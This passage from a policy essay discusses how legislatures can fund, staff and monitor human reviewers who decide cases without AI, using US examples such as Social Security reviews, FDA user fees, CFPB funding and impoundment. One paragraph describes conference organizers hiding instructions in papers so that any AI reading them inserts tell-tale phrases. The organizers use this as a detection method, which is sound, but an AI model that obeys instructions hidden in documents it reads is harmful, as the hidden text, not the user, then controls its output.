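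If the law set only a minimum number of reviews, the agency might have one exhausted person rush through all 300 cases, so paragraph 4 also sets a minimum number of staff. Four half-time reviewers provide the same hours as two full-time ones but are less vulnerable to resignations. At the 2025 departure rate, a team of four has about a 1 in 7 chance of losing at least half its members within a year, compared with 1 in 3 for a team of two. But half-time reviewers may spend the rest of their time working with the AI and pick up its habits. The rule on leave is there because the Education Department kept its civil-rights investigators on the payroll for months while barring them from working.

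An agency can miss a staffing minimum even when the law states it explicitly. Congress used to require at least 21,370 Border Patrol agents, a group with strong political support, but GAO found the agency about 1,900 short in May 2017. It couldn't recruit fast enough to replace the agents who left. Paragraph 6 therefore attaches a consequence to missing the minimum number of reviews.

The waiver is modeled on another part of Social Security law. Most people on disability benefits are due for a fresh medical review at least every three years, but the agency can waive that schedule in states with too much work, provided the state has made a good-faith effort to meet proper staffing requirements. The agency must also report its waivers to Congress. The staffing condition means that an agency can't create a shortage through neglect and then use it as an excuse. Looser wording is risky. The same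 law bars any initial disability decision until the agency has made "every reasonable effort" to have a qualified doctor or psychologist complete the medical part of the case, but an agency with too few doctors can argue that it tried. Halving the sample for one quarter, as paragraph 5 allows, reduces precision only slightly.

Paragraph 6 limits only refusals and cuts, because a complete ban on using the AI would make everybody wait. If 20 percent of the 30,000 cases in a quarter were refusals, the agency would need 32 reviewers to decide those 6,000 cases without the AI. That gives a manager a strong reason to keep four part-time reviewers. But some applicants whom the agency was about to refuse wrongly would wait longer for the right answer. People already on benefits would keep receiving them in the meantime.

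US federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury of their own, so the right to sue belongs to people who have lost something. An advocacy group that objected to a missing random sample would probably fail that test. A claimant refused by AI during a breach has a better case, and a court could give her the unaided human decision she should have had. She can sue only if she knows about the breach, so the agency has to publish its counts. Other countries may allow advocacy groups or an ombudsman to bring the case, which would help claimants who can't afford a lawyer.

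Paragraph 8 requires a review but has no expiry date. A clause that lapsed every five years unless renewed could disappear during an efficiency drive because the legislature was too busy to renew it. The annual reporting requirement for Social Security's reviews lapsed, and Congress reinstated it in a 2004 law. The drawback of having no expiry date is that a floor that no longer does any good can stay in force because the legislature is too busy to remove it.

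### Whether floors freeze obsolete work

Meat inspection is a strong example against floors. Congress designed the system in 1906, when inspectors could catch many dangers by looking at, touching and smelling the carcass. Bacteria such as salmonella, which inspectors can't see, later became a greater concern, but the law still required someone to examine every carcass. The 2000 ruling hindered the Department of Agriculture's attempt to free inspectors for other checks. The reform may have been too lax about who did the inspecting, but the department had a real reason to want it.

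Social Security's floor has been more flexible. Congress set it at 15 percent in fiscal 1981, raised it to 35 and then 65 percent, and in 1990 replaced it with a lower one and told the agency to target likely errors. The floor for adult SSI awards started at 20 percent in fiscal 2006 (*42 USC 1383b*) and reached 50 percent in 2008. A phased start gives an agency time to recruit and the legislature a chance to stop if the early results are poor.

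Still, the 50 percent floor for disability insurance hasn't changed since 1990, although the tools for finding errors have changed a great deal. The average return of $12 per dollar doesn't show that half is the right share. If the model ranks cases well, the last awards reviewed to reach 50 percent probably contain far fewer errors than the first, and reviewing them may not pay for itself. Adult SSI reviews return only $3.30 per dollar on average, so they are the most likely to include some that lose money. If the agency published results for each level of predicted risk, Congress could see which reviews are worth the money, then raise the floor for one program and lower it for the other.

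The objection is strongest against floors that require people to do most of an agency's casework by hand. It is much weaker against a small random sample, which the agency needs to learn whether human review has become obsolete. The model clause would cost about $200,000 a year, so if unaided review turned out to be worthless as soon as the law passed, the agency would waste about $1 million before the first five-year evaluation. In the earlier example, a sample of about this size avoided $5.4 million of harm by catching a single serious fault early.

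## Funding the reviewers so that the money reaches them

The model clause would cost the invented agency about $200,000 a year, and without that money the clause would be a requirement with no staff to carry it out from the first day. A legislature can pay for reviewers through a separate line in the budget, reserve money for their particular task, charge the firms whose applications they review, or fund them without a yearly vote. These options are listed roughly from easiest to hardest for a budget committee to cut. The money can still go unspent under any of them, as several agencies found in 2025 and 2026.

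### A separate line in the budget

US agencies often receive one large sum for their running costs and divide it up themselves. The Indian Health Service paid for a program for disabled children in the Southwest out of such a sum, then ended the program in the 1980s. Congressional committees had known about the program for years, but Congress had never passed a law setting money aside for it. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the agency was free to spend the money on something else.

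Managers could end an AI-free track in the same way if its money came from the general budget. Listing the track in a budget request or a committee report wouldn't stop them, because only an amount written into the spending act binds the agency.

Even if the appropriations act sets an amount for reviewers' posts, the posts can stay empty. The nuclear security agency has its own appropriation for federal staff, and its workforce shrank while that appropriation rose.

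### Money reserved for a purpose

The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration (SSA)* (2026) puts the agency's main administrative budget for fiscal 2025 at $14.1 billion, of which Congress dedicated $1.9 billion to "program integrity". This work is mostly new medical reviews of people already on disability benefits and checks that people on SSI still qualify financially. The agency has to spend the dedicated money on this work and report to Congress on how it spent it.

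Congress also made the money easy to approve. Legal caps limited most yearly spending from fiscal 2012 to 2021 and again in 2024 and 2025. Only the first $273 million for this work counted toward the cap, so a committee could add more, up to a yearly maximum, without taking it from another program. Lawmakers accepted the exception because the reviews reduce later benefit payments, as do Social Security's second reviews of new awards. It would be hard to get a similar exception for an AI-free track that finds wrongful refusals.

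Congress reserved money for these reviews from 1996 to 2002, stopped for six years, and resumed in 2009. During the gap the agency still had its general budget and a legal duty to do the reviews. But its inspector general reported in 2010 that full medical reviews had fallen by about two-thirds between 2004 and 2008, and that about 1.5 million were overdue. The general budget was tight in those years too, so the loss of reserved money may not fully explain the decline.

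The reserved money has also held up fairly well in lean years. When automatic cuts took effect in 2013, it shrank by 1.8 percent, while the rest of the administrative budget shrank by 3.7 percent. In 2025 it grew by $52 million while the rest stayed the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration (SSA)* (2025).

But Social Security hired almost nobody that year. The larger sum may have paid for overtime or software, so it doesn't show how many people were doing the reviews. Suppose the invented agency has $800,000 reserved for its 8 unaided reviewers, and a freeze leaves two posts empty. The agency can't lawfully spend the spare $200,000 on ordinary claims, so it gains nothing from the vacancies. Its managers therefore have a reason to ask for an exemption from the freeze, though someone else decides whether to grant it.

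### Fees from the firms under review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges companies fees to review their products. *Following layoffs, the future of FDA's user fee programs* (Gaffney, 2025) puts these fees at a little less than half of the agency's funding. Congress introduced them for prescription drugs in 1992 so that the FDA could hire more reviewers. In BioSpace's *Threat to FDA User Fees Program Could Set US Back 35 Years*, the investor David Beier says the average review used to take 2.5 years and now takes 10 months.

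A legislature might let fees replace its own funding, so Congress attached two conditions to the drug fees. FDA may keep them only if its ordinary appropriation stays at or above the 1997 level, adjusted for inflation, and it must spend a minimum amount of that appropriation on drug reviews. The fees for biosimilars, which are close copies of biological drugs, carry a similar spending minimum, which was $25.9 million for fiscal 2024. A former official told Axios that FDA exceeded this minimum by more than $10 million that year but had barely met it in the previous four years (*FDA cuts threaten medical product review programs*, 2025).

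The conditions make a small cut expensive. Suppose a permit agency's 8-person track costs $800,000, with $600,000 coming from fees that the agency may keep only if it contributes the other $200,000. A manager who cuts the contribution by $20,000 loses the $600,000 as well. This strongly deters a manager who knows about the conditions, but an official cutting staff across the whole government may not know about them. An agency could also lose its fees by accident if enough staff paid from the ordinary budget resigned to push its spending below the minimum.

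#### Whether fees protected FDA's reviewers

In February 2025 the health department fired many recently hired FDA employees, including reviewers. AdvaMed, the lobby group for medical device makers, asked the department to reverse the decision, and within days FDA was inviting many of them back. RAPS's *FDA rehires some laid off staff* (2025) quotes a comment that industry fees rather than taxes had mainly paid for many of these people. Firing them therefore saved taxpayers little, and the companies had reason to complain that they weren't getting the reviews they had paid for.

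Officials said the FDA's 3,500 layoffs of April 1 would not affect reviewers or inspectors, but Dunn, Florence and colleagues (2025), in *Mass Layoffs at FDA Could Have the Greatest Impact on Products*, still expected approval dates to become less predictable. Citeline, a trade publisher, reported that the layoffs were designed to spare product reviewers but hit many people critical to their work. Gibson Dunn's *FDA’s User Fee Programs at a Crossroads* mentions project managers and the staff who review drug labels among those affected.

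The layoffs also removed 15 people who were preparing to negotiate the next round of fees, according to Fierce Pharma's *RFK Jr.'s FDA staff cuts claimed key user fee negotiators*. FDA then asked negotiators to return, as BioSpace's *FDA Rehires User Fee Negotiators After Mass Employee Layoffs* reports. Whoever planned the layoffs had apparently not checked which employees FDA needed to negotiate the fees that provide almost half its income.

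Gaffney feared that the layoffs would push spending below the legal minimum and cause a "catastrophic collapse" of the fee programs. This doesn't seem to have happened. Gingery (2026) reports in *US FDA Layoffs Did Not Curtail Some PDUFA Spending* that FDA's payroll costs under the prescription drug fee program rose between fiscal 2024 and 2025. But a payroll can grow while the staff shrinks, for example through pay rises or payouts to people who leave.

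Resignations were a separate problem. *FDA reverses course on RTO order after layoffs and resignations* (Perrone, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the FDA let review staff work from home again because departures threatened basic operations. GAO found that departures across the health department during 2025 equalled 25.5 percent of the workforce, while new hires equalled 3.4 percent.

Fees probably helped bring back the reviewers fired in February by giving a well-organized industry a stake in those jobs. It's harder to say whether officials spared reviewers in April because of fees, since they also exempted food inspectors, whose work depends much less on fees.

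#### What fees would do to an AI-free track

Companies that pay for a review expect a say in it. The drug industry, which wants quick decisions, negotiates performance goals with the FDA every five years. If permit applicants paid for an AI-free track, they would want it to find wrongful refusals but would care little whether it found wrongful approvals. An agency also can't reasonably charge people claiming benefits, because they often have little money.

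A legislature could instead tie the reviewers' budget to the AI contract. If the invented agency pays $600,000 a year for its AI, a rule requiring it to spend an additional third of that sum on unaided review would cover the $200,000 sample. The money would grow as the agency used more AI. But the money would stop if the agency withdrew the AI, which is when the agency would most need people who can work without it. This method therefore suits the measuring sample but not fallback staff.

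### Funding without a yearly vote

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) polices banks and lenders on behalf of their customers. Congress created it in 2010 and funded it through the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, so that it wouldn't depend on yearly appropriations. Each quarter its director requests the amount he or she considers reasonably necessary, up to a legal limit. The Supreme Court upheld this in 2024. Congress can still change the arrangement, and in July 2025 it cut the limit by almost half.

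The administration then tried to stop the money altogether. The CFPB draws on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", and on November 7, 2025, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the phrase meant profits. The Federal Reserve had started losing money in September 2022, so on this reading the CFPB had nothing to draw on. Russell Vought, who heads OMB and was the CFPB's acting director, decided not to request any money.

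On December 30, Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected this theory as a "transparent attempt to starve" the agency (Fortune, 2025). Vought requested $145 million for the first quarter of 2026 but maintained that she was wrong. In March another judge, Edward Davila, ordered the CFPB to keep requesting funds, with no end date, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds* (2026). Berry (2026) reported on September 28, in *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, that a third judge had called the attempt unlawful and unconstitutional.

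Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026) defends the administration's reading of "earnings" as profits. It argues that if the word meant all revenue, the CFPB could draw money even while the Federal Reserve was losing money, which would create a problem under the constitutional clause that gives Congress control of spending. Davila answered that a profits test would probably leave the CFPB unfunded during an economic crisis, when consumers most need it. He also held that the CFPB's director has no authority to define another institution's earnings.

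The courts have preserved the funding so far, but the director still decides how much is "reasonably necessary". A director who wants a small agency can conclude that it needs little money. A law that funds a review track this way should therefore fix the amount by formula and have the treasury pay it on a set date, without a request. It should also draw on a source that no one can argue has run out.

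This kind of funding didn't prevent attempts to lay off the CFPB's staff either. The administration first tried to dismiss up to 90 percent of them, and after several defeats in court it proposed cutting about two-thirds. An appeals court stopped that plan from taking effect immediately, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). Berry's *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a judge approved an agreement with the union that puts mass layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director. The staff kept their jobs mainly because of these lawsuits, though winning them would have helped little if the agency had run out of money.

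### A ban on layoffs

Congress can also forbid an agency to spend money on layoffs. The Continuing Appropriations Act, 2026, which ended a six-week government shutdown, barred agencies from using federal funds to start, announce or carry out a reduction in force between November 12, 2025, and January 30, 2026. It also cancelled the layoffs agencies had begun since October 1. The Education Department had sent 137 layoff notices to its civil-rights staff in October, within the period covered by the cancellation.

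Such a ban is quick to write and easy to understand, and it applies to every unit, including small ones that no legislator has heard of. But it protected people only from layoffs, which made up less than 2 percent of departures in 2025. GAO also counted 10,243 people who took early retirement because of a layoff or reorganization, and 2,235 who left to avoid dismissal or demotion. Including them brings the total to only about 5 percent of departures. A ban covering the whole year might have persuaded some people who took deferred resignation to stay, but nobody can say how many.

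At the 2025 departure rate, a team of 8 reviewers would have about a 3 in 10 chance of losing at least one member during the 11-week ban on layoffs. The act didn't require agencies to replace people who left, and the president's hiring freeze continued. The ban might increase the pressure on some units. An agency that has to save money and can't lay anyone off will leave more vacancies unfilled, so the cuts fall wherever people happen to resign. A manager can also keep a reviewer on the payroll but give her different work.

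To protect a track from attrition, a law has to push the agency to fill vacancies, as paragraph 4 of the model clause does.

### Money provided but not spent

Impoundment is the executive's delay or refusal to spend money the legislature has provided. Congress restricted it in the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, after President Nixon withheld funds for programs he opposed. Under the act, a president who wants to cancel funding sends Congress a special message and may withhold the money for 45 days. The president must then release the money unless Congress has passed a bill cancelling the funding within that time.

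Many appropriations expire at the end of the fiscal year on September 30, so if the president sends the message after about the middle of August, the money can expire before the 45 days are over. This tactic is called a pocket rescission. GAO's *What is a “Pocket Rescission” and is It Legal?* says the law doesn't allow it, but the White House argues that the act permits the tactic because it doesn't expressly prohibit it.

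In August 2025 President Trump used a pocket rescission to block $4.9 billion in foreign aid, the first use of the tactic in nearly 50 years, according to Freking (2026), in *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*. Humanitarian groups sued and won in a lower court, but the Supreme Court let the administration withhold about $4 billion while the case continued. The Court said the administration had made a sufficient showing that the 1974 act barred the groups from suing, and that the harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh the harm to the groups. It added that its order "should not be read as a final determination on the merits".

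On September 25, 2026, the president did it again, this time with domestic programs. He proposed cancelling $810 million from 11 accounts, including money for health, education and housing support, with five days left in the fiscal year and the House in recess until after the November elections. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) concluded that he could not legally withhold the money past its expiry date. Vought dismissed this as partisan, and Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) explains that the opinion is unlikely to have any practical effect unless GAO sues. The 1974 act lets GAO do so only after notifying Congress and waiting 25 days.

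Six states sued immediately, in the last hours of the fiscal year, as did a group that helps students from migrant families go to college, which was trying to save about $25 million. Judge Jia Cobb temporarily stopped $56 million in housing support, about 7 percent of the total, from expiring (Scholtes, Dumay and Cheney, 2026, *Barrage of lawsuits targets Trump’s funding cancellation*). The foreign-affairs argument doesn't apply to these programs, so the administration's case looks weaker than in 2025, but the question of who may sue remains.

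Roll Call's *Appropriators seek ways to curb Trump's spending cancellations* (2026) reports that senators of both parties called the cancellations illegal, and that Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, said Congress shouldn't rely on the courts to protect its spending power. In *Congress Must Enact Strong Guardrails for 2027 in Spending Bills* (2026), the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, calls on legislators to include limits in the next round of spending bills.

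A pocket rescission is the most visible way to withhold money, but OMB can also do it without an announcement because it releases appropriations to agencies in instalments. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds* argues that the administration had been withholding the $810 million for months before it told Congress. The think tank strongly opposes the policy, but a housing program that expects its money in spring and still lacks it in summer has a problem whether or not a judge later rules the withholding illegal.

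An agency can also underspend by hiring slowly. Its managers can say that recruitment takes time, which is often true, and an outsider would find it hard to prove that they were withholding money on purpose. Few people would have a reason to sue over a $200,000 track, since the lawsuit could easily cost more than that.

Legislators can make a review track's money harder to withhold by giving it no expiry date. The FDA's drug fees don't expire, and during the 2025 shutdown the agency used fees left over from earlier years to keep reviewing drugs, although it couldn't accept new applications that required a fee. A president can still delay spending such money, but can't cancel it by waiting for it to expire. But unspent money accumulates, and a budget official may reasonably ask why a unit with a large balance needs more.

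### Who pays for the protection

Protecting part of a budget shifts cuts onto services that lack protection. At Social Security, for example, the money reserved for program integrity almost quadrupled between 2009 and 2025, while the rest of the administrative budget rose by 25 percent, which was less than inflation. For 2026, the president and a House committee proposed raising program integrity funding by $494 million, or 26 percent, with no increase for the rest, which pays for work such as answering the phone and deciding new claims.

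The spending caps complicate the objection, because most of the reserved money didn't count toward them. Under the caps, a committee that refused that money would not have had more to spend on phone lines. Reserved money also hasn't always fared better than other spending. It fell by 13 percent between 2017 and 2021, while the rest of the budget grew by 6 percent.

However, adding staff is harder than increasing a budget. State examiners who review people already on benefits could be deciding new claims instead, and one reason Social Security gave for moving those reviews to a federal unit was to shorten the wait for new applicants. If an agency can't hire, reserving money for reviews may take experienced staff away from new claims.

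The more of a budget is protected, the deeper the cuts to the rest. The invented agency spends $4.6 million a year on its 46 reviewers. If it must cut that by 10 percent but protects the $200,000 sample, everything else shrinks by 10.5 percent. Protecting the whole 8-person track raises that figure to 12.1 percent, and protecting half the budget raises it to 20 percent. Protecting one small sample therefore adds very little to the cuts elsewhere, but a legislature that protected every small unit would no longer be able to set priorities.

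Budget officials also object, fairly, that permanent funding removes the yearly vote, which forces someone to ask whether the reviewers are still worth paying for. The model clause's evaluation every five years would partly replace that vote, provided legislators read the results.

### Which arrangement meets which threat

The table also includes a duty to fill vacancies and money with no expiry date, because the other funding arrangements do little about attrition or withheld funds.

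| Arrangement | Budget cut | Layoff | Attrition | Withheld funds | Diversion to other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate line in the spending act | Makes a cut visible | No | No | No | Limits it, if the line covers only reviewers |
| Money reserved for a task | Fairly good record | No | No | No | Bars other uses of the money |
| Fees with a spending condition | Yes, if the agency meets the condition | Sometimes, through pressure from firms | No | Partly, if fees don't expire | Bars other uses of the fees |
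| Funding without a yearly vote | Yes, until the law changes | No | No | Only if payment is automatic | No |
| Ban on layoffs | No | Yes, while it lasts | No | No | No |
| Duty to fill vacancies | No | Partly | Yes, if suitable people apply | No | Only if the post is tied to the task |
| Money with no expiry date | No | No | No | Prevents expiry but not delay | No |

For the measuring sample, the invented agency could combine four of these. The spending act would reserve $200,000 for unaided review, the treasury would pay it automatically each quarter, and the money would not expire. The agency would have to advertise any vacancy, though it would still need to find people who want the job.

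Fallback staff are harder to fund this way. If 40 percent of cases were urgent, the agency would need 18 additional reviewers to handle them in an outage. These reviewers would cost $1.8 million a year and spend most of their time on ordinary AI-assisted work. If Congress reserved money for unaided review alone, the agency couldn't use it to pay them for their ordinary work. If the reserve covered ordinary casework too, managers could keep spending it after the reviewers had stopped practising without AI. The law would have to tie the money to something an outsider can count, such as the number of cases each of these reviewers decides unaided every year.

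## Reporting that shows whether the reviewers are still there

A review track can stop working while its funding, posts and legal mandate remain in place. Unless somebody regularly reports on the work, the legislature will find out during an outage or a scandal. An agency could publish five figures every quarter: the number of filled posts, the share of cases reviewers decide without the AI, the time per case, how often reviewers disagree with the AI, and the backlog. Once or twice a year, it could add the results of a timed exercise with the AI switched off.

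### What each figure can hide

A count of filled posts includes people who are no longer working, such as the Education Department staff who spent months on paid leave. According to GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026), the Defense Department's civilian headcount fell by only 2.8 percent between January and the start of September 2025, then by 5.3 percent in a single month as deferred resignations took effect. Many of the people who resigned had stopped working long before that month.

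An agency can also raise the percentage of posts filled by abolishing the empty ones. If two of eight reviewers leave and their posts are abolished, the agency can report six out of six. The Defense Department told its components to expect to lose the post when an employee took deferred resignation. Navy guidance went further, requiring the Navy to eliminate one position for every employee who applied to leave, even those it turned down. The hours people spent on unaided cases are harder to distort than the percentage of posts filled. Reports should also count contractors separately. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has to publish staffing information on a website, and under the U.S. Code it can't count a post held by a contractor as one of its own.

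The reported share of cases decided unaided is accurate only if reviewers tell the truth about using AI. In 2026, some of the researchers reviewing papers for the International Conference on Machine Learning agreed to a ban on using AI language models. The organizers hid an instruction in each paper, invisible to a human reader, telling any AI to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that this caught 506 reviewers who had broken the ban, in 795 reviews. The method works mainly on people who paste in the AI's text unchanged, so the true number was probably higher. An agency could put similar hidden instructions in the copies it gives to unaided reviewers, but never in the copies its own AI reads.

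Time per case is hard to interpret whether it rises or falls. A fall from 2 hours to 1 may mean that reviewers are copying the AI, or that the cases have become simpler. A rise may mean that the cases are harder or that reviewers are out of practice. If reviewers fill in their own timesheets, they may report times close to what the staffing plan assumed, regardless of how long the cases took.

Agreement with the AI near 100 percent may mean that the AI is accurate, or that reviewers are copying its answers. If unaided reviewers are wrong in 10 percent of yes-or-no cases, even a perfect AI would disagree with them in 10 percent, so 99 percent agreement would suggest copying. The agency can check by entering a deliberately wrong AI answer in a few test files. Reviewers working unaided would not know that answer, so if they keep reaching it, they are copying. High disagreement is also ambiguous,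 because either the AI or the reviewers may have got worse, so the agency should also report who turned out to be right.

A small backlog may mean only that the track receives few cases or closes them carelessly. Managers can also shrink the backlog in a measuring sample by dropping unfinished cases, which are often the hardest. Suppose the AI is wrong in 36 of 1,200 sampled cases, or 3 percent. If managers drop 60 difficult cases that contain half of those errors, the measured error rate falls to 1.6 percent. The report should give the number of cases drawn, finished and dropped, and the age of the oldest case still waiting.

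The exercise is the most direct test of fallback capacity, but managers can improve the result by choosing the day, the cases and the best staff. The result can also depend on help that won't come in a real emergency. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads the US response to disasters, borrows volunteers from other agencies when its own staff can't cope. It expected about 240 for the 2026 hurricane season, down from 600 the year before, according to GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026). The agencies that lend those volunteers had been losing staff too. A review office that plans to borrow caseworkers from its neighbours has the same weakness, since an efficiency drive usually affects all of them at once.

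### A track that looks fully staffed

Suppose the invented agency's 8 reviewers begin the year as planned, deciding 1,500 cases a quarter and spending 2 hours on each. Claims then pile up elsewhere, and managers lend every reviewer to a claims team for half the week. To keep deciding 1,500 cases a quarter, the reviewers start looking up the AI's answer in two cases out of three. Two reviewers retire, and the agency replaces them with caseworkers who have never decided a case without AI.

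| Measure | First quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Filled posts | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Cases recorded as unaided | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Cases waiting | 40 | 40 |
| Average time per case | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Disagreements with the AI | 186 | 72 |
| Cases finished in a one-day exercise | 24 | 16 |

A legislator who saw only headcount, caseload and backlog would think nothing had changed. Easier cases could explain the shorter times and some of the drop in disagreements, but not why the staff were a third slower in an exercise that used the same kind of cases both times.

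Only about 500 of the 1,500 decisions are still independent. If an update now doubled the AI's error rate from 3 to 6 percent, reviewers would find about 27 errors in those 500 cases. That is fewer than the roughly 40 they found in the first quarter, when the AI was working normally, so the AI would seem to have improved.

### Impact statements before a cut

Quarterly figures show damage after it has happened, but a legislature can also require an agency to analyse the effects of a cut before making it. Since 2021, US law has barred the Defense Department from reducing its planned civilian workforce without analysing the impact on seven things, including workload, readiness and full costs.

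The department nevertheless lost 78,375 civilian employees, or 9.9 percent, during 2025. GAO examined 12 of the department's components and found that they had done some analysis but had not consistently covered the seven elements. The Navy believed it had the required analysis but couldn't produce it. The department also had no plan to learn from the cuts, although it accepted GAO's recommendation to make one. Officials reported some early benefits, such as better-organized offices, but also strained capacity.

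For its own deferred resignation program, the department wrongly put the burden of proof on components that wanted to keep people, by requiring the analysis from them. The National Guard asked for no exemptions and so did no analysis. The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which checks what contractors charge, had won an exemption for its auditors in the earlier, government-wide program. It didn't ask again because the defense secretary wanted exemptions to be rare, and auditors made up too much of its staff for that.

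Officials also said the law didn't apply to the hiring freeze or to the dismissal of probationary employees. Congress closed part of this gap in December 2025. The duty to analyse cuts now extends to unplanned cuts of 50 or more employees, and the department must send its analysis to Congress every year, according to PolicyRisk's online copy of the statute, *General Policy for Total Force Management*. An agency under such a law could still close an 8-person review track without doing any analysis.

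FEMA had less of a plan when more than 4,300 people left it in fiscal 2025, out of an average workforce of about 25,000. GAO found that FEMA had not based the cuts on any analysis of the staff it had or would need for future disasters. FEMA had withdrawn its strategic plan in May 2025 and was waiting for advice from a presidential review council, which missed three deadlines. In early 2026 FEMA let the appointments of 152 disaster workers lapse, and by May it was offering them new appointments.

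GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring FEMA to base major staffing decisions on workforce planning and to report the results before each hurricane season. Neither is a requirement yet. The Senate confirmed a FEMA administrator in August 2026, but in an update after that, GAO still listed its recommendation for a new strategic plan as open.

An impact statement for a review track could fit on a page. If the invented agency closed its 5 percent track, it would lose its estimate of the AI's error rate, which is now accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points. It could also finish only about 7,100 cases in a three-month outage, down from about 8,600. Halving the track would widen the margin of error only to about 0.6 points and leave enough staff for 7,900 cases. A budget official who saw those numbers might reasonably choose to halve it.

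The track's managers should write the page before anyone asks for it. In February 2025 the Defense Department gave its components two days to identify probationary employees who weren't critical, which is too little time to work out what a reviewer contributes. The law should also specify which figures the page must include, because a loosely worded duty makes a vague document more likely. Mark Takano, the senior Democrat on the House Veterans' Affairs Committee, complained that Congress had received "little more than a half-page notification and a 10-page slide deck" about a reorganization of the country's largest health system (Stars and Stripes, 2026).

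### Thresholds that force action

A legislature can decide in advance what happens when a reported figure crosses a threshold. The mildest consequence is that the agency must notify the legislature, and VA already has such a rule. According to PolicyRisk, VA must send Congress a detailed plan and wait 45 days before a reorganization that cuts a field office's staff by 15 percent in a year or 25 percent over two years. At a House hearing, VA Secretary Doug Collins was asked for the legal opinion on how this rule applied to his own reorganization. He said the department would follow the law once the applicable "targets" were met (The Nimitz Group newsletter, *The House's Turn with Secretary Collins*).

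The rule covers planned reorganizations, so VA can lose many people to resignation without triggering it. Federal News Network's *VA on track to cut nearly 30K jobs* (2025) reports that when VA announced in 2025 that it would shed nearly 30,000 staff without a formal layoff, Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that it had achieved a reduction in force "without accountability and transparency". A small review team could also disappear without coming near the threshold, since eight reviewers in an office of 400 are only 2 percent of its staff. A trigger for a review track should be based on the track's own hours and apply whatever the reason for the loss.

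The U.S. Congress' *Optimizing the VA Workforce for Veterans Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in the Senate in April 2026, would add a stronger notice rule for layoffs at VA. VA would have to give Congress and the affected staff 60 days' notice, with a justification and the numbers for each office. If it didn't, the Merit Systems Protection Board would have to halt or cancel the layoff until it did. This rule, too, would leave out resignations.

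A threshold can also make hiring easier. VA's inspector general asks every VA medical center each year which jobs it has severe trouble filling, and the secretary may then hire for those jobs without following some of the usual rules. VA OIG's *OIG Determination of Veterans Health Administration's Severe Occupational Staffing Shortages* (2025) counted 4,434 such shortages, 50 percent more than the year before. The law permits faster hiring but doesn't require it, and the inspector general doesn't verify the centers' answers. Almanza, writing for the American Legion's California branch, notes that some critical jobs have stayed on the list for more than a decade. A review track would need an automatic exemption from the usual hiring rules, and even then the agency would have to find people who wanted the work.

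The strongest consequence is a limit on using the AI until staffing recovers. Paragraph 6 of the model clause proposes such a limit, and the hard stop in meat inspection is an existing law that works similarly. The invented agency could use all three consequences in turn. If unaided hours fell 15 percent below plan for a quarter, it would notify the legislature. At 25 percent below, it would be exempt from any hiring freeze for reviewer posts. If it missed the legal minimum of cases for two quarters, it would have to limit its use of the AI.

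The number of disagreements with the AI is better used to trigger an inquiry than a penalty. With 1,500 cases and 186 expected disagreements, chance would take the count below about 160 or above about 212 only about once in five years, so the 72 in the example would need an explanation. But if managers faced a penalty for a low count, reviewers could disagree more often, with or without good reason.

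### Who does the reporting

Managers who have borrowed the reviewers for other work are badly placed to report that the review track has stopped. Inspectors general are the obvious alternative, but their offices have been losing staff. By the end of May 2026, inspector general offices in Cabinet departments had on average 19 percent fewer staff than in December 2024, according to *Oversight diminished* (2026), by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service. In the first half of fiscal 2026, these offices issued on average 15 percent fewer audit reports and 25 percent fewer investigative reports than in 2020–24.

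A count of reports doesn't show how much each one covered, and two departments' offices issued more audits than before. Still, the three offices that lost the largest share of their staff, at Treasury, Education and Housing and Urban Development, also had the steepest falls in investigative reports, each by more than half. President Trump had fired 11 of the 13 Cabinet inspectors general. In NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, an unnamed senior official said the remaining staff were "scared to death to do anything". That is one person's account, but the drop in reports is consistent with it. An office in that position is unlikely to spend time on a $200,000 review track.

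An inspector general also needs access to documents and staff. When the U.S. Department of Education's inspector general examined the department's 2025 cuts, the department withheld some documents, cancelled staff interviews and insisted that its lawyers attend any new ones. The department said court orders constrained it, but the inspector general's office replied that the department had never explained how granting access would risk breaching those orders. The final report, published in June 2026, described the department as it was in March 2025, so a legislator who relied on it would have learned about the empty offices almost 15 months late.

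Public data can get around some of this. In January 2026 OPM launched a website with monthly figures on the federal workforce. When GAO asked OPM about its own staff cuts, OPM refused to meet, answered no written questions and supplied none of the documents requested. GAO (2026) still established from the website that OPM had lost 35 percent of its staff by March 2026, and that 57 percent of those who left had at least 11 years' service. It couldn't establish why OPM had made the changes or how they had affected OPM's work.

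Another limitation of the website for a review track is that workforce data don't distinguish people who decide cases unaided from colleagues who approve the AI's proposals. An agency could give the unaided reviewers their own job code, much as VA already uses extra codes to identify specialties within broad occupations, such as infection-control nurses. An outsider could then see within weeks that the number of unaided reviewers had dropped, but not that the remaining ones had started copying the AI's proposals.

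It is therefore best to divide the reporting. Headcount can come from payroll data, and the office that draws the random sample can publish the case figures without clearance from the managers who run the AI. An outside auditor then needs only to check a few files and watch the exercise. The head of the track should also be able to tell the legislature when funding is too low. The Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs* reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general did this in its budget documents, warning that a proposed 13 percent cut would "substantially inhibit" its work.

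### Whether anyone reads the reports

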